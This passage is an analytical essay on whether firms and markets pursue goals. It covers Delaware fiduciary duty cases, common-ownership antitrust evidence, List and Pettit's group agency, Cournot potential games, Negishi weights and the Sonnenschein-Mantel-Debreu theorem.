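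The law therefore gives directors an aim to profess but leaves them great freedom in how to pursue it. A director who wants to be generous can usually describe generosity as good for business. In their later article *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales say that legal rulings have helped keep shareholder value as the standard despite its economic weaknesses, even though shareholders increasingly press companies on social and environmental issues, sometimes in ways that may lower market value.

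Even if directors should serve shareholders, it is unclear which of the shareholders' interests they should serve. James McRitchie, who sued Meta's directors, argued that most shareholders own many companies and so depend on the economy as a whole. In June 2023, institutional investors owned 75 per cent of Meta's publicly traded Class A shares, and many of them had a legal duty to diversify. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, had about $67.6 billion in Meta stock. He held only 13.6 per cent of the company's equity, but his special shares carried ten votes each and gave him majority control.

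If one of Meta's policies added $1 billion to its own value but took $3 billion from other companies, perhaps by harming their workers, a fund that owned 2 per cent of every company would lose $40 million overall. Zuckerberg would gain $136 million on his Meta shares, less whatever he lost on his other investments. McRitchie alleged that Meta had made choices of this kind. He cited news reports that Meta had found that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls, but did not act on the finding because young users were vital to its revenue. He also pointed out that Meta had highlighted $5 billion of spending on safety but spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021. The defendants included Marc Andreessen, a Meta board member who wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

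Laster (2024), the Delaware judge who heard *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, dismissed the case. At that stage he had to treat the allegations as true, so he made no finding about what Meta had done. He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular corporation, an idea he considered so basic that earlier courts had not needed to state it. Managing a company for diversified investors would mean asking with each decision what was best for the whole economy, and courts would have to judge the answers of directors with large stakes in their own company. Laster thought McRitchie had in effect rediscovered externalities, the costs or benefits that fall on people outside a business, and noted that regulation and taxes can deal with harmful ones.

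The single-firm duty is only a default, since Laster also held that a corporation's founders can write a duty to diversified investors into its charter. The law also lets founders set up a "benefit corporation", which must pursue a positive social and environmental effect as well as profit. The ruling does not necessarily forbid an ordinary board from considering the wider economy. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) agrees that directors have no duty to reduce externalities for diversified shareholders, but says the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on whether they may choose to.

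Delaware's legislature has since overruled a 2024 decision against agreements that shift control of a company from its board to a shareholder, and in March 2025 it gave more protection to deals in which a controlling shareholder has a personal interest. These amendments kept the single-firm duty but give controlling shareholders more room to pursue aims that other shareholders may not share.

### Prices and investments

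A company that maximises profit should charge more where customers are less sensitive to price. In a standard model, it sets the price at *cε*/(*ε* − 1), where *c* is the cost of one more unit and *ε* is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. If a jar of coffee costs a supermarket $2, the most profitable price is $2.50 in a neighbourhood where *ε* is 5 and $3 where *ε* is 3.

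In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) used checkout data from 73 chains of food stores, drugstores and mass merchandisers to estimate how strongly each store's sales responded to price changes. Customers' sensitivity to price varied a good deal within chains, but most chains charged nearly the same price for a product in all their stores. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that the median chain gave up $16 million of profit a year by not charging the best prices their model could find.

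Chains did take some account of their customers, since average prices differed between chains broadly as the model predicted. Profit therefore explains roughly how expensive a chain is, but it explains much less well how the chain's prices vary from store to store.

People in the industry often blamed managers' inertia or said that varying prices would hurt the brand. If the second explanation is right, uniform prices might be profitable, since angry shoppers could cost a chain more than $16 million. But an economist who explains every apparent loss as a hidden gain is choosing a goal to fit whatever the company did, as Dennett's critics would with the lectern. The brand explanation needs its own evidence, such as sales falling after shoppers learn that they are paying more than people across town.

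Investment provides another test. A company's cost of capital is the return its investors and lenders could expect elsewhere at similar risk. To maximise its value, a company should usually accept any project expected to return more than this. If the cost of capital is 8 per cent, a project that costs €100 today and returns €112 in a year adds about €3.70 to the company's value, since €112 divided by 1.08 is about €103.70. A company that requires a 15 per cent return will reject the project and forgo that gain.

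In *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2023) collected the returns that companies say they require, and companies' estimates of their cost of capital, from transcripts of calls between managers and investors. When the cost of capital fell, companies lowered their required returns by much less on average. The average gap between required returns and the cost of capital widened substantially over recent decades, and companies with larger gaps later invested less.

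Companies may have good reasons to require returns above the cost of capital. Managers have limited time, their forecasts may be too optimistic, and a project that looks worthwhile today may be even better next year. These reasons do not as easily explain why the gap grows whenever capital becomes cheaper. Gormsen and Huber attribute part of the change to market power combined with managers' beliefs about how to create value. Companies that face little competition can keep demanding high returns without being punished for it. The finding counts against the view that companies reinvest whenever there is value to be gained, because these companies appear to have left worthwhile projects undone.

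### When the same funds own the competitors

Investment funds often own large stakes in several companies that compete with one another. Suppose two airlines fly the same route, and a lower fare would add $10 million to the first airline's profit but take $15 million from the second's. If the first airline maximises only its own profit, it cuts the fare. An investor who owns equal shares of both would prefer that it did not, because the airlines' combined profit would fall by $5 million. Economists model the first airline as if it maximised its own profit plus a weight, *κ*, times its rival's. At *κ* = 0 it competes as usual, and at *κ* = 1 the two behave like a single company. In this example, the airline would not cut the fare if *κ* were above two thirds.

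This is the same conflict as in the Meta case, but here the shareholders gain from considering other companies and the public may lose. Hart and Zingales say that managers who maximise the combined value of many companies may avoid harming one another's businesses, but may also be able to share a monopoly without making an agreement that competition authorities could prosecute.

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, tested whether American air fares are higher when the same investors own competing airlines. Market concentration is usually measured by adding the squares of the companies' percentage market shares, so a market split equally between two airlines scores 5,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. The paper uses a modified version that adds points when competitors share investors. Two equal airlines with exactly the same owners would score 10,000.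 The researchers found that fares on a route rose over time as this measure rose, and estimated that fares were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been if separate investors had owned each airline.

A fall in fares could also change who owns airline shares, so "Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" uses a change in ownership that had nothing to do with fares. In 2009 the asset manager BlackRock bought a rival, Barclays Global Investors, which combined the two firms' stakes in many companies, including airlines. Fares rose more on the routes where the purchase most increased common ownership among competing airlines.

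Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. They traced the correlation to the market shares in the modified measure rather than to the part that reflects who owns and controls the airlines. An airline's share of a route depends partly on its fares, and both may respond to changes in demand. The measure can therefore rise and fall with fares even if common ownership has no effect on them.

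In *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry*, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) tested two models of cereal makers' aims against prices and sales. The makers appeared to maximise their own profits rather than also give weight to the profits of rivals with the same owners. This is some of the more direct evidence that a company's own profit guides its prices. But the test only compares two models, so it cannot show that cereal makers earn as much profit as they could.

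It is also unclear how a fund would get an airline to keep fares high. The airline's managers may never hear from the fund about fares, and their pay often depends on their own company's shares, as it does at Meta. One proposed answer is that the fund need not do anything, because managers may put less effort into competing if no large shareholder presses them to. If so, fares could be high without anyone choosing common profit as a goal.

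Texas and ten other states made a more direct accusation in November 2024, when they sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard. According to Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, the states alleged that the three had used their shares in coal companies to pressure those companies to produce less. The states cited the funds' membership of climate initiatives and their votes at shareholder meetings. Reuters' *BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street ask court to dismiss US antitrust lawsuit* reported that the funds called the states' theories "half-baked and untested" in asking for dismissal, and said the states had given no example of a fund telling a coal company to cut output.

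In August 2025, the court let the federal antitrust claims go ahead, finding that the states had plausibly alleged an agreement, lower output, and higher prices in some markets between 2019 and 2022. The states still had to prove these allegations. BlackRock replied in September that coal production had declined because power stations had needed less coal for years, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

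If pressure from the funds did reduce coal output, their motive would still be unclear. Investors seeking joint profit would want coal companies to produce less so that they could all charge more, but investors worried about the climate would also want less coal. The court counted the funds' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as evidence that they might have agreed to act together. The price of coal doesn't settle the question either. Weaker demand alone would normally lower it, but it could have risen for other reasons, such as more expensive natural gas. Telling the motives apart would require a case where the two kinds of investors would want different things, such as a coal company that could profit by expanding while its competitors cut back.

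Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million, without admitting that it had broken the law. BlackRock and State Street continued to contest the suit and asked the judge to dismiss claims based on what people had paid for electricity, arguing that too many other markets and companies lay between those bills and the funds' investments. BlackRock wrote in its August 2026 quarterly report that it was still defending the suit, which by then involved thirteen states.

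The settlement requires Vanguard, for five years, to vote its American funds' shares and talk to companies solely in the financial interest of the funds' investors. Vanguard must not urge a company to cut its carbon emissions. *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that Vanguard also may not sell shares, or threaten to, to influence a company's behavior. But the settlement defines the investors' financial interest as the best long-term returns for each fund, which need not mean the highest profit for each company. If Azar and his co-authors are right about air fares, a fund that owns shares in every airline may earn more when none of them competes too hard.

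## Can a market be an agent in the way a company can?

Jensen and Meckling thought that crediting a firm with intentions was as much a mistake as crediting the wheat market with them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit disagree about the firm. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that some groups, including many companies, are agents in their own right, with beliefs and aims that can differ from those of their members. They think a company's agency depends on how its people organise themselves, not on anything it contains besides those people. People in a market are organised very differently.

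### How a board can hold a view that most directors reject

Suppose a company will build a battery factory only if demand for batteries will double (*p*) and lithium will stay cheap (*q*). Three directors vote on *p*, on *q*, and on whether both are true.

| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
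| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every director is consistent. B and C each reject one claim, so they also reject the combination. But the majority accepts *p*, accepts *q*, and denies that both are true. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A debating society could tolerate this inconsistency, but a company has to act on its judgments. It might borrow money because it believes demand will double, decline to insure against higher lithium prices because it believes lithium will stay cheap, and then refuse to build because it believes the two won't both happen. It would then be paying interest on money it has no use for.

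Changing the number of votes needed doesn't help if the rule counts all directors equally and treats every claim alike. List and Pettit proved a general version of this in 2002, and the table shows it for three directors. Suppose two votes are enough to pass a claim. Then *p* and *q* both pass, so "*p* and *q*" must pass too, although only A voted for it. That means one vote is enough, so the denial of *p* also passes on C's vote, and the board contradicts itself. Now suppose two votes are not enough. Then *p* fails, and since the board has to take a view either way, the denial of *p* passes on C's vote alone. One vote is therefore enough, so "*p* and *q*" passes on A's vote even though *p* fails.

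To be consistent, the board therefore has to treat some claims differently from others. It can vote only on *p* and on *q* and deduce the rest, which List and Pettit call the premise-based procedure. The company then builds the factory, even though two of its three directors each reject one of the conditions for building it. If the board instead votes only on the combination, it will reject the factory, but it must also give up *p* or *q*, and the vote does not settle which. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, points out that this is a weaker basis for agency, because we expect an agent to have views about the reasons for its decisions. Pettit favours a third method, in which the directors look at the clashing results, discuss them and change some of their votes, so a director may vote against her own opinion to make the company's views consistent.

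In practice, the board might accept *p* in January and *q* in March, then consider the factory in June. The directors may not notice a clash with their earlier decisions unless somebody has kept minutes and the board treats those decisions as binding.

List and Pettit argue that the gap between the company's view and the majority's shows that we cannot easily reduce facts about the company to facts about its members. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) replies that this does not follow. The table partly supports the reply, since anyone who knows the procedure and the directors' views on *p* and *q* can work out what the board will decide. But the procedure is a fact about how the company works, and someone who knew only that most directors opposed the factory would predict the wrong decision.

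### Directors who vote to win

List and Pettit count a group as an agent if Dennett's intentional stance is the best way to explain and predict what it does. Moen accepts the test but thinks groups often fail it because their members vote strategically.

Director B, for example, believes *p* but opposes the factory. Under the premise-based procedure, the factory goes ahead if B votes honestly. If B votes against *p* instead, only A supports *p* and the factory fails. C can also block the factory by voting against *q*. If both vote this way, the board rejects two claims that most of its directors believe. This would surprise an observer who expected the company to weigh the evidence, but not one who knew what B and C wanted.

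In Moen's main example, a political party votes on whether greenhouse gases cause global warming, whether it should support cutting emissions if they do, and whether it should support the cuts. Every member accepts the science, but two thirds oppose the cuts. These opponents vote against the science to keep the cuts out of the party's programme, so the party denies something that all its members believe. The lie looks unnecessary, since their honest votes on the second question would already have blocked the cuts. Moen answers that members may lie as insurance, in case others change their minds or are lying themselves.

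A group can also, without any dishonesty, reach a view that none of its members holds. Suppose a company's engineers judge whether a new phone will be ready by May, and its sales staff judge whether a phone ready by May would outsell last year's. Both answer yes, so the company concludes that the phone will outsell last year's. Yet the engineers distrust the sales forecast, the sales staff distrust the engineers' date, and no one believes the conclusion. Moen describes a case with this structure and treats such a belief as a malfunction, though he allows that it is a special case. A realist about group agents can point out that the company will probably order parts for a bestseller. If so, its official view predicts the order better than its employees' private opinions do.

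List and Pettit wanted a theory that works with "real people, who behave strategically when this is expedient". They showed that members have no reason to vote dishonestly if the group settles each claim separately and extra support for a claim can never cause the group to reject it. But when claims are logically connected, any rule that meets both conditions and keeps the group consistent must either make one member a dictator or sometimes overrule the members when they are unanimous. List and Pettit therefore suggest changing what members care about. People who want their colleagues' esteem might come to care more about judging the reasons correctly than about getting their way. Moen objects that this describes ideal members, whereas the intentional stance is supposed to help us predict real groups.

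Realists can reply that individuals also deny awkward facts. Moen imagines a woman called Linda who rejects climate science because she doesn't want to consume less. We would still treat Linda as an agent and predict that she will dismiss the next climate report, and we can predict the same of the party. Moen thinks the cases differ because Linda does not contain smaller agents with strategies of their own. That is a real difference in where the behaviour comes from, but Dennett's test is whether the pattern helps us predict, and it does in both cases.

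Rovane (2014) questions the contrast. She holds that rational unity always takes effort and will, whether in a group, a whole human life or part of a person. If she is right, a board that works to keep its views consistent is doing something each of us also has to do.

Moen's objection is most convincing for groups whose members fight over a few connected votes. When a company is considering a merger, it may well be better to ask what each director wants. But a supplier can predict that a company will pay its invoices next month without knowing anything about the people in the accounts department, and the prediction still holds if half of them leave. Moen doesn't claim that treating a group as an agent never works. Even if his objection succeeded fully, it would not support the claim that markets are agents, because companies would then be collections of agents too.

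### A network of bond traders

Pettit does not extend his theory to markets, and he describes the bond market as "just a network of bond traders". Suppose a government announces a large tax cut without explaining how it will pay for the cut. Bond prices fall, and commentators say the bond market has rejected the budget. One trader sold because she expects inflation, another because his fund needed cash, and a third because she guessed that the other two would sell. The three traders never considered the budget together.

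When a company rejects a project, one can usually find out where and when it decided. For example, the board may have voted and its secretary recorded the result. Next year's managers can read the minutes and will have to explain themselves if they ignore them. A bank can hold the company to a loan agreement even after the finance director who signed it has left. This works because employees and directors accept certain procedures as settling what the company will do, even if they would have preferred something else.

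Unlike a company, a market has no meeting where its traders could adopt an aim for it. A trader keeps records of her own promises, but if she sells bonds on Monday and buys them back on Tuesday, she has not broken any commitment made by the bond market. A finance minister cannot negotiate with the market, because nobody has the authority to promise that lenders will accept a higher deficit in return for lower spending next year. The minister can only try to persuade many separate lenders.

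A market is distinct from the organisation that runs it, though the two are easy to confuse. A stock exchange is often a company, with a board and a rulebook. That company can decide to suspend trading, but it does not decide what the shares are worth.

Still, a market does have something like opinions. List and Pettit require an agent's beliefs to fit one another, to fit the facts, and to lead to suitable action. Prices can meet the first requirement rather well. Suppose people trade three kinds of ticket. The first pays €1 if *p* is true, the second if *q* is true, and the third if both are true. The first two sell for 70 cents each and the third for 30 cents. These prices don't fit together, since two claims that are each 70 per cent likely must both be true at least 40 per cent of the time. A trader can therefore sell one each of the first two tickets for €1.40 in total and buy one of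 the third for 30 cents, which leaves her with €1.10. If *p* and *q* are both true, she pays out €2 and collects €1. If only one is true she pays €1, and if neither is true she pays nothing. She keeps at least 10 cents in every case, and other traders who do the same will push the prices back into line.

Somebody on a company's board has to compare its judgements and care whether they are consistent, whereas the ticket market becomes consistent because somebody wants to make 10 cents from inconsistent prices. Prices also respond to news, so to some extent they fit the facts. A price of 70 cents may resemble a belief that *p* is likely, but nothing in the ticket market resembles a wish for *p* to be true. The market also fails List and Pettit's requirement that members can act on the group's behalf, because no one buys or sells on behalf of the market.

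Balcerowski, in *Why are markets social groups?*, thinks that markets are more than collections of people looking for profit. On this account, people in a market share a readiness to trade with partners they haven't yet identified. Even a single sale is a collective action, because buyer and seller share a standard for its success. That may be enough to make a market a social group, but the standard covers only the sale. A baker and her customer both want the loaf and the money to change hands, but they need not agree on how much bread the city should have.

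### Groups without a boardroom

List and Pettit's conditions may be too strict. Some philosophers argue that a whole society can have goals and act to achieve them, even though it is much more loosely organised than a company. During an epidemic, for example, a society might aim to slow infections. Not everyone who contributes has to share that goal, since a person who sells masks at a high price purely for profit may still help.

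One objection is that a society's ends are redundant, because whatever the society does depends on what individuals do. Defenders of the view answer with functionalism, the theory that something counts as a belief or a desire because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. A person's wish to travel depends entirely on her brain cells, but it still helps to explain why she bought a ticket. Defenders also use functionalism to answer the objections that a society doesn't directly control its own behaviour and that its ends are only a manner of speaking.

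The mask seller resembles Smith's baker, but this argument does not show that markets have ends of their own. The case for societies as agents mentions the economy only to show that there can be real causes at more than one level, and does not claim that the economy is an agent or has ends. In an epidemic, ministers and many citizens want infections to fall, follow the figures and change their plans when the figures get worse, so the mask seller contributes to an end that other people already have. In a bread market, by contrast, there may be nobody trying to keep the whole city supplied.

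Other philosophers think even a society needs some way of making decisions to count as an agent. Pogge (2011), in *Is it legitimate to talk about "society" as an agent*, was uneasy about statements that society approves of one thing or condemns another. But he thought a society could be said to act where it has a decision procedure that its members widely recognise. His example was Danish society's refusal to recognise polygamous marriages, though the agent in such a case might simply be the Danish state.

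Social movements raise the same problem, as *How Social Movements Bear Collective Duties* (2025) explains. Stephanie Collins holds that a group needs a decision-making procedure before it can have duties, while Bill Wringe thinks a group can do without one if its members share a certain kind of moral experience. Both conditions concern duties rather than goals, but even Wringe's looser one would exclude most markets, because two strangers who trade a bond through a computer need not feel that they are part of a group.

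### Many ends and no ranking

Hayek reached a similar conclusion about markets by considering ends rather than procedures. He linked the market's lack of a single ranking of ends to the difference between commands and rules. As Book Samurai summarises it, a command directs a particular action towards a known result, while a rule guides conduct in cases nobody can foresee. For example, a manager tells a driver to deliver timber to a specific building site. Contract law requires people to keep their agreements but lets them choose what to agree on, so one customer can buy timber for a church and another for a casino.

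Prices do not clearly provide the missing ranking, because what people offer depends on how much money they have as well as on what they need and value. Suppose a wheat farmer and a golf course both want the last tanker of water in a dry week. The golf course offers €300 and the farmer €200, so the golf course gets the water. A week later the farmer inherits some money, offers €400 and gets the next tanker. The crops need no more water than before, and nobody has changed their mind about the relative importance of wheat and golf. If the market ranks the two uses at all, its ranking changed because the farmer had more money.

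Hayek suggested judging a market order by how much it improves a randomly chosen person's chances of achieving their own ends. This standard is for the people who choose the rules, and it does not require the market to pursue anything.

However, a company can have goals without a shared ranking. Suppose three directors have to choose between growth, dividends and safety. A ranks them in that order, B prefers dividends, then safety, then growth, and C prefers safety, then growth, then dividends. Two of the three prefer growth to dividends, two prefer dividends to safety, and two prefer safety to growth, so the majority has no consistent ranking. The company can still adopt growth as its goal if its rules let the chair decide, and its employees can then work towards growth while caring mainly about their wages. A company differs from a market in having a procedure for settling on an aim when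 its members disagree.

Something can also have a goal without ranking its ends. Ranking matters when several ends compete for the same means. A thermostat set to 20°C has only one end, so it has nothing to rank, and the same is true of Pettit's robot when it sets a bottle upright. Hayek's argument gives good reason to deny that a market is like a giant enterprise, with a plan that puts schools above yachts or the reverse, but it doesn't rule out a market with one simple goal, such as bringing supply and demand into balance.

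In a 1968 lecture on competition, Hayek described the way people's plans adjust to one another in a market as negative feedback, the mechanism that Rosenblueth and colleagues had used to define purpose. A baker with unsold loaves at closing time bakes fewer the next day, and one with a queue outside bakes more. But each baker responds to her own sales, and none measures the shortage across the city. The strictest version of the feedback account requires a separate part that registers the error, so on that version the bakers have goals but the market does not. On a looser version, the market might have a goal too, if supply kept returning to balance despite many kinds of obstacles.

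## Does a market as a whole behave as if it were maximising something?

A market that returns to balance after a disturbance may settle at the point where some quantity is as large as possible. By 1994, economists had identified this quantity for two extremes. A monopolist maximises profit, and a perfectly competitive market behaves as if somebody were maximising social welfare, even though the people and firms in it have selfish aims. In *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, Slade (1994) asked whether the firms in an oligopoly, an industry of a few firms that each try to anticipate the others, also act as if one agent were maximising a "fictitious" objective, and what that objective could be.

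The answers for the extremes are already awkward for anyone who says that markets seek profit, because only the monopoly maximises it.

### What two cement makers maximise

Suppose an island buys all its cement from local firms. The price of a tonne, in euros, is 100 minus the number of tonnes sold each day, and a tonne costs €10 to make. Each firm decides how much to produce, taking the other firms' output as given, and the price settles where buyers will take everything the firms produce. The nineteenth-century French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot developed this model.

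A single firm that sells *Q* tonnes earns 90 − *Q* on each tonne, so its profit is *Q*(90 − *Q*). Profit is largest at 45 tonnes, where the price is €55 and the profit is €2,025. The buyers gain too, since some would have paid almost €100 for a tonne that cost them €55. Their gains add up to €1,012.50. Economists call profit plus buyers' gains the total surplus, and use it to measure welfare in a single market. Here it is €3,037.50.

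If there are two firms, which produce *q*₁ and *q*₂, the first earns *q*₁(90 − *q*₁ − *q*₂). Extra output raises this profit at a rate of 90 − 2*q*₁ − *q*₂ per tonne, so the firm expands until that rate is zero. The other firm does the same, and both conditions hold only when each firm produces 30 tonnes. The same calculation works for any number of firms:

| Firms | Total output | Price | Total profit | Total surplus |
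|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | 55 | 2,025 | 3,037.5 |
| Two | 60 | 40 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Nine | 81 | 19 | 729 | 4,009.5 |
| Perfect competition | 90 | 10 | 0 | 4,050 |

As in the cake market, each firm tries to maximise its own profit, but competition destroys the profit that the system as a whole is said to seek.

The University of Toronto's *Cournot's duopoly model* explains that there are normally outputs at which both firms would earn more than in equilibrium. If each firm here cut back to 22.5 tonnes, each would earn €1,012.50 instead of €900. But either could then raise its own profit to about €1,139 by producing 33.75 tonnes, so neither can rely on the other to limit its output. Investors who owned both firms would want both to limit output, which is why economists study common ownership as a route to joint profit.

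Profit and welfare can conflict in the same way under other demand curves. Condorelli and Szentes, in *Surplus sharing in Cournot oligopoly* (2022), compared the equilibria that a Cournot industry could reach across all possible demand curves. The equilibrium that is best for buyers wastes no surplus and gives the industry the least profit.

The two-firm cement industry does maximise something, though. To find it, one looks for a function of both outputs that rises and falls with each firm's own profit when that firm alone changes its output. Its slope with respect to *q*₁ must therefore be 90 − 2*q*₁ − *q*₂, and its slope with respect to *q*₂ must be 90 − 2*q*₂ − *q*₁. The terms 90*q*₁ − *q*₁² − *q*₁*q*₂ have the right slope for the first firm. Adding 90*q*₂ − *q*₂² gives the right slope for the other firm and leaves the first slope unchanged. The result is

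*F* = 90(*q*₁ + *q*₂) − *q*₁² − *q*₂² − *q*₁*q*₂.

Both slopes are zero only where each firm produces 30 tonnes. The function falls in every direction from that point, so it peaks there at 2,700.

Suppose the first firm raises its output to 40 tonnes while the other stays at 30. The first firm's profit drops from 900 to 800, and *F* drops by the same amount, from 2,700 to 2,600. The other firm loses 300 because the price has fallen. The first firm ignores that loss and *F* excludes it, so *F* and total profit peak at different outputs.

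With *n* firms that produce equal amounts, the corresponding function is 90*Q* − *Q*²(*n* + 1)/(2*n*). Total profit is 90*Q* − *Q*², and total surplus is 90*Q* − *Q*²/2. A little algebra then shows that the as-if objective is

(1/*n*) × total profit + (1 − 1/*n*) × total surplus.

For two firms, half of 1,800 plus half of 3,600 gives the 2,700 found above. For one firm the formula is just profit, and it approaches total surplus as the number of firms grows, so Slade's two extremes are the two ends of one scale. Bergstrom and Varian, in *Two Remarks on Cournot Equilibria*, also offered an answer to what a Cournot equilibrium maximises.

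No cement maker aims to maximise this mixture. An owner who had never heard of total surplus, or who wished customers ill, would choose the same output. The mixture also changes whenever a firm enters or leaves. If a tenth firm joins nine others, the weight on profit falls from one ninth to one tenth.

*F* can also be written as total surplus minus half the sum of the firms' squared outputs. This formula is the same for any number of firms, so one could argue that the aim only appears to change because of how we wrote it. But the two firms' owners have a good reason to merge, since merging raises their combined profit from 1,800 to 2,025. The merger lowers *F*, the quantity that the market supposedly maximises, from 2,700 to 2,025, and nothing in the model pushes it back up. A system with *F* as its goal would resist mergers, or at least offset their effect.

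Other functions also peak at the equilibrium. One is "minus the squared distance from 30 tonnes each", but, like the desires that Dennett invented for his lectern, it can be written down only once we know the outcome. *F* is more informative because it also gives each firm's gain or loss from changing its output alone. However, it does so because we built it from the firms' profits.

### Industries that maximise nothing

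Game theorists call a situation with such a function a potential game. In his lecture slides *Potential Games*, Yildiz (2024) points out that the players in one may respond to incentives as though they shared a single payoff, even when their interests conflict considerably. His examples include Cournot's oligopoly and the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose confessing takes a year off a prisoner's own sentence and adds three years to the other prisoner's. Each serves two years if both stay silent and four if both confess. Each is a year better off confessing, whatever the other does, so the pair behave as if they were maximising the number of confessions, even though neither wants that and their total time in prison is longest when both confess.

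Some industries don't have even this kind of objective. For example, a famous biscuit brand and a cheap imitator might each choose between red and blue packets. The imitator sells more if the packets match, and the brand sells more if they differ. If both start with red, the brand changes to blue and the imitator follows. The brand then goes back to red, and the imitator follows again. A quantity that rose whenever either firm gained would have risen four times, yet both firms are back where they started, so no such quantity can exist.

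Slade found the exact conditions under which an industry's equilibria look the same to an observer as the solution to a single maximisation problem. She also showed that an equilibrium that is not a maximum of that problem's function is generally unstable, so firms are unlikely to stay there for long.

Where an as-if objective exists, it can make firms' behaviour much easier to predict. In *The Fictitious Payoff Function* (1989), Slade used one to turn the difficult problem of predicting several firms' strategies over time into an ordinary search for a maximum. This saves calculation, as Dennett's intentional stance does when an observer predicts a chess computer's moves from its goal. But the observer needs to know only that goal, while anyone using an as-if objective must first know what each firm gains from each choice.

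Pellegrino (2023), in *Product Differentiation and Oligopoly*, modelled America's publicly traded companies as a potential game, using the product descriptions in their annual filings to judge how closely any two compete. He estimated that in 2019 they made about $3 trillion of profit while their customers gained more than $10 trillion. Pellegrino (2025), the published version, puts the customers' gains at almost three times profits. If a single owner had run all the companies to maximise their joint profit, total surplus would have been about a tenth lower and the customers' gains about 38 per cent lower.

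These figures rest on the assumption that each company pursues its own profit, so they are not evidence that companies do. If the assumption is right, they suggest how far the American economy is from maximising total profit. The companies' share of the surplus rose from about 15.5 per cent in 1996 to 22.7 per cent in 2019. Over those years, some companies became much more productive than others, and many came to face fewer close substitutes. The as-if objective depends on both, so it changed too.

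### A weighted sum for the whole economy

Total surplus works less well as a measure for an entire economy because it counts what people would pay, which depends on their wealth, as the wheat farmer and the golf course showed. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi showed that, under the usual assumptions of perfect competition, a whole economy in equilibrium behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of everybody's utility, with weights that depend on who owns what. A person's utility is a number that represents how well their preferences are satisfied.

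Suppose Anna and Ben are the only people in an economy with twelve loaves of bread and twelve bottles of wine. Each has a utility equal to the logarithm of their loaves plus the logarithm of their bottles. If Anna starts with all the bread and Ben with all the wine, they trade at one loaf per bottle until each has six of both. This outcome maximises the unweighted sum of their utilities. If Anna instead starts with all the bread and half the wine, the price stays the same, but she ends up with nine of each good and Ben with three. The market again maximises a sum of their utilities, but with Anna's weighted three times as heavily as Ben's.

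An extra loaf would add about three times as much to Ben's utility as to Anna's, and the weights exactly cancel this difference. In general, Negishi's weights are larger for people who gain less utility from an extra euro, and these tend to be the rich. If maximising this sum were the economy's goal, the goal would be to satisfy people in proportion to what they already own.

The result that a competitive economy maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities means only that it wastes nothing, in the sense that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, note that, with utilities of the usual shape, any outcome with this property, called Pareto optimality, maximises some weighted sum. A government that confiscated everything and handed it out without waste would therefore also maximise such a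 sum, with larger weights on the people it favoured.

The weights usually can't be worked out in advance either, because they depend on people's wealth, which depends on the very prices one wants to predict. When the price of oil rises, the owners of oilfields become richer and count for more in the sum. An economy can also have several equilibria, each with its own prices and therefore its own weights.

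### When consistent people make an inconsistent crowd

A person with a fixed income and stable tastes shops consistently. If she buys one basket of goods when she could afford another, she will not later buy the second when she could afford the first. If the combined purchases in a whole economy were consistent in this way, one might describe the economy as a single individual with preferences.

But a market need not behave as if it were maximising something. Suppose that Anna again owns twelve loaves and Ben twelve bottles, but that Anna always has two loaves with each bottle and Ben always has two bottles with each loaf. When a loaf costs €2 and a bottle €1, Anna's bread is worth €24, and she wants 9.6 loaves and 4.8 bottles. Ben's wine is worth €12, and he wants three loaves and six bottles. When a loaf costs €1 and a bottle €2, Anna's bread is worth €12, and she wants six loaves and three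 bottles. Ben's wine is worth €24, and he wants 4.8 loaves and 9.6 bottles.

| | Loaf €2, bottle €1 | Loaf €1, bottle €2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loaves the pair want | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Bottles the pair want | 10.8 | 12.6 |
| Cost of this basket | €36 | €36 |
| Cost of the other column's basket | €34.20 | €34.20 |

At each set of prices, Anna and Ben together choose one basket although they could have bought the other for less. Each of them chooses consistently, but their combined choices are inconsistent because a rise in the price of bread moves money to Anna, who likes bread more than Ben does.

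In the early 1970s the American economist Hugo Sonnenschein asked how much of people's consistency survives when one adds up their demands. Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu each answered within months. The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem concerns excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want minus the amount they already have. Total excess demand has three properties:

- It does not jump when prices change slightly.
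- It stays the same if all prices double.
- Its total value is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.

Debreu proved that, for any pattern of excess demand with these properties, some population of ordinary, consistent consumers would produce it, so long as no price gets too close to zero. Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, report that the population needs no more consumers than there are goods. Mantel showed that the result holds even if every consumer would buy exactly twice as much of everything on twice the income.

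The theorem is consistent with Negishi's result. When a loaf and a bottle cost the same, Anna wants eight loaves and four bottles, Ben wants four loaves and eight bottles, and the market clears. Neither can be made better off without making the other worse off, so the outcome maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. But the economy does not tend towards it. If bread becomes slightly more expensive than wine, Anna and Ben together want more than the twelve loaves available. The shortage raises the price of bread, which makes Anna richer, and the shortage persists, so the price keeps rising. Equal prices give the only equilibrium in which neither good is free, and any small disturbance moves the economy away from it.

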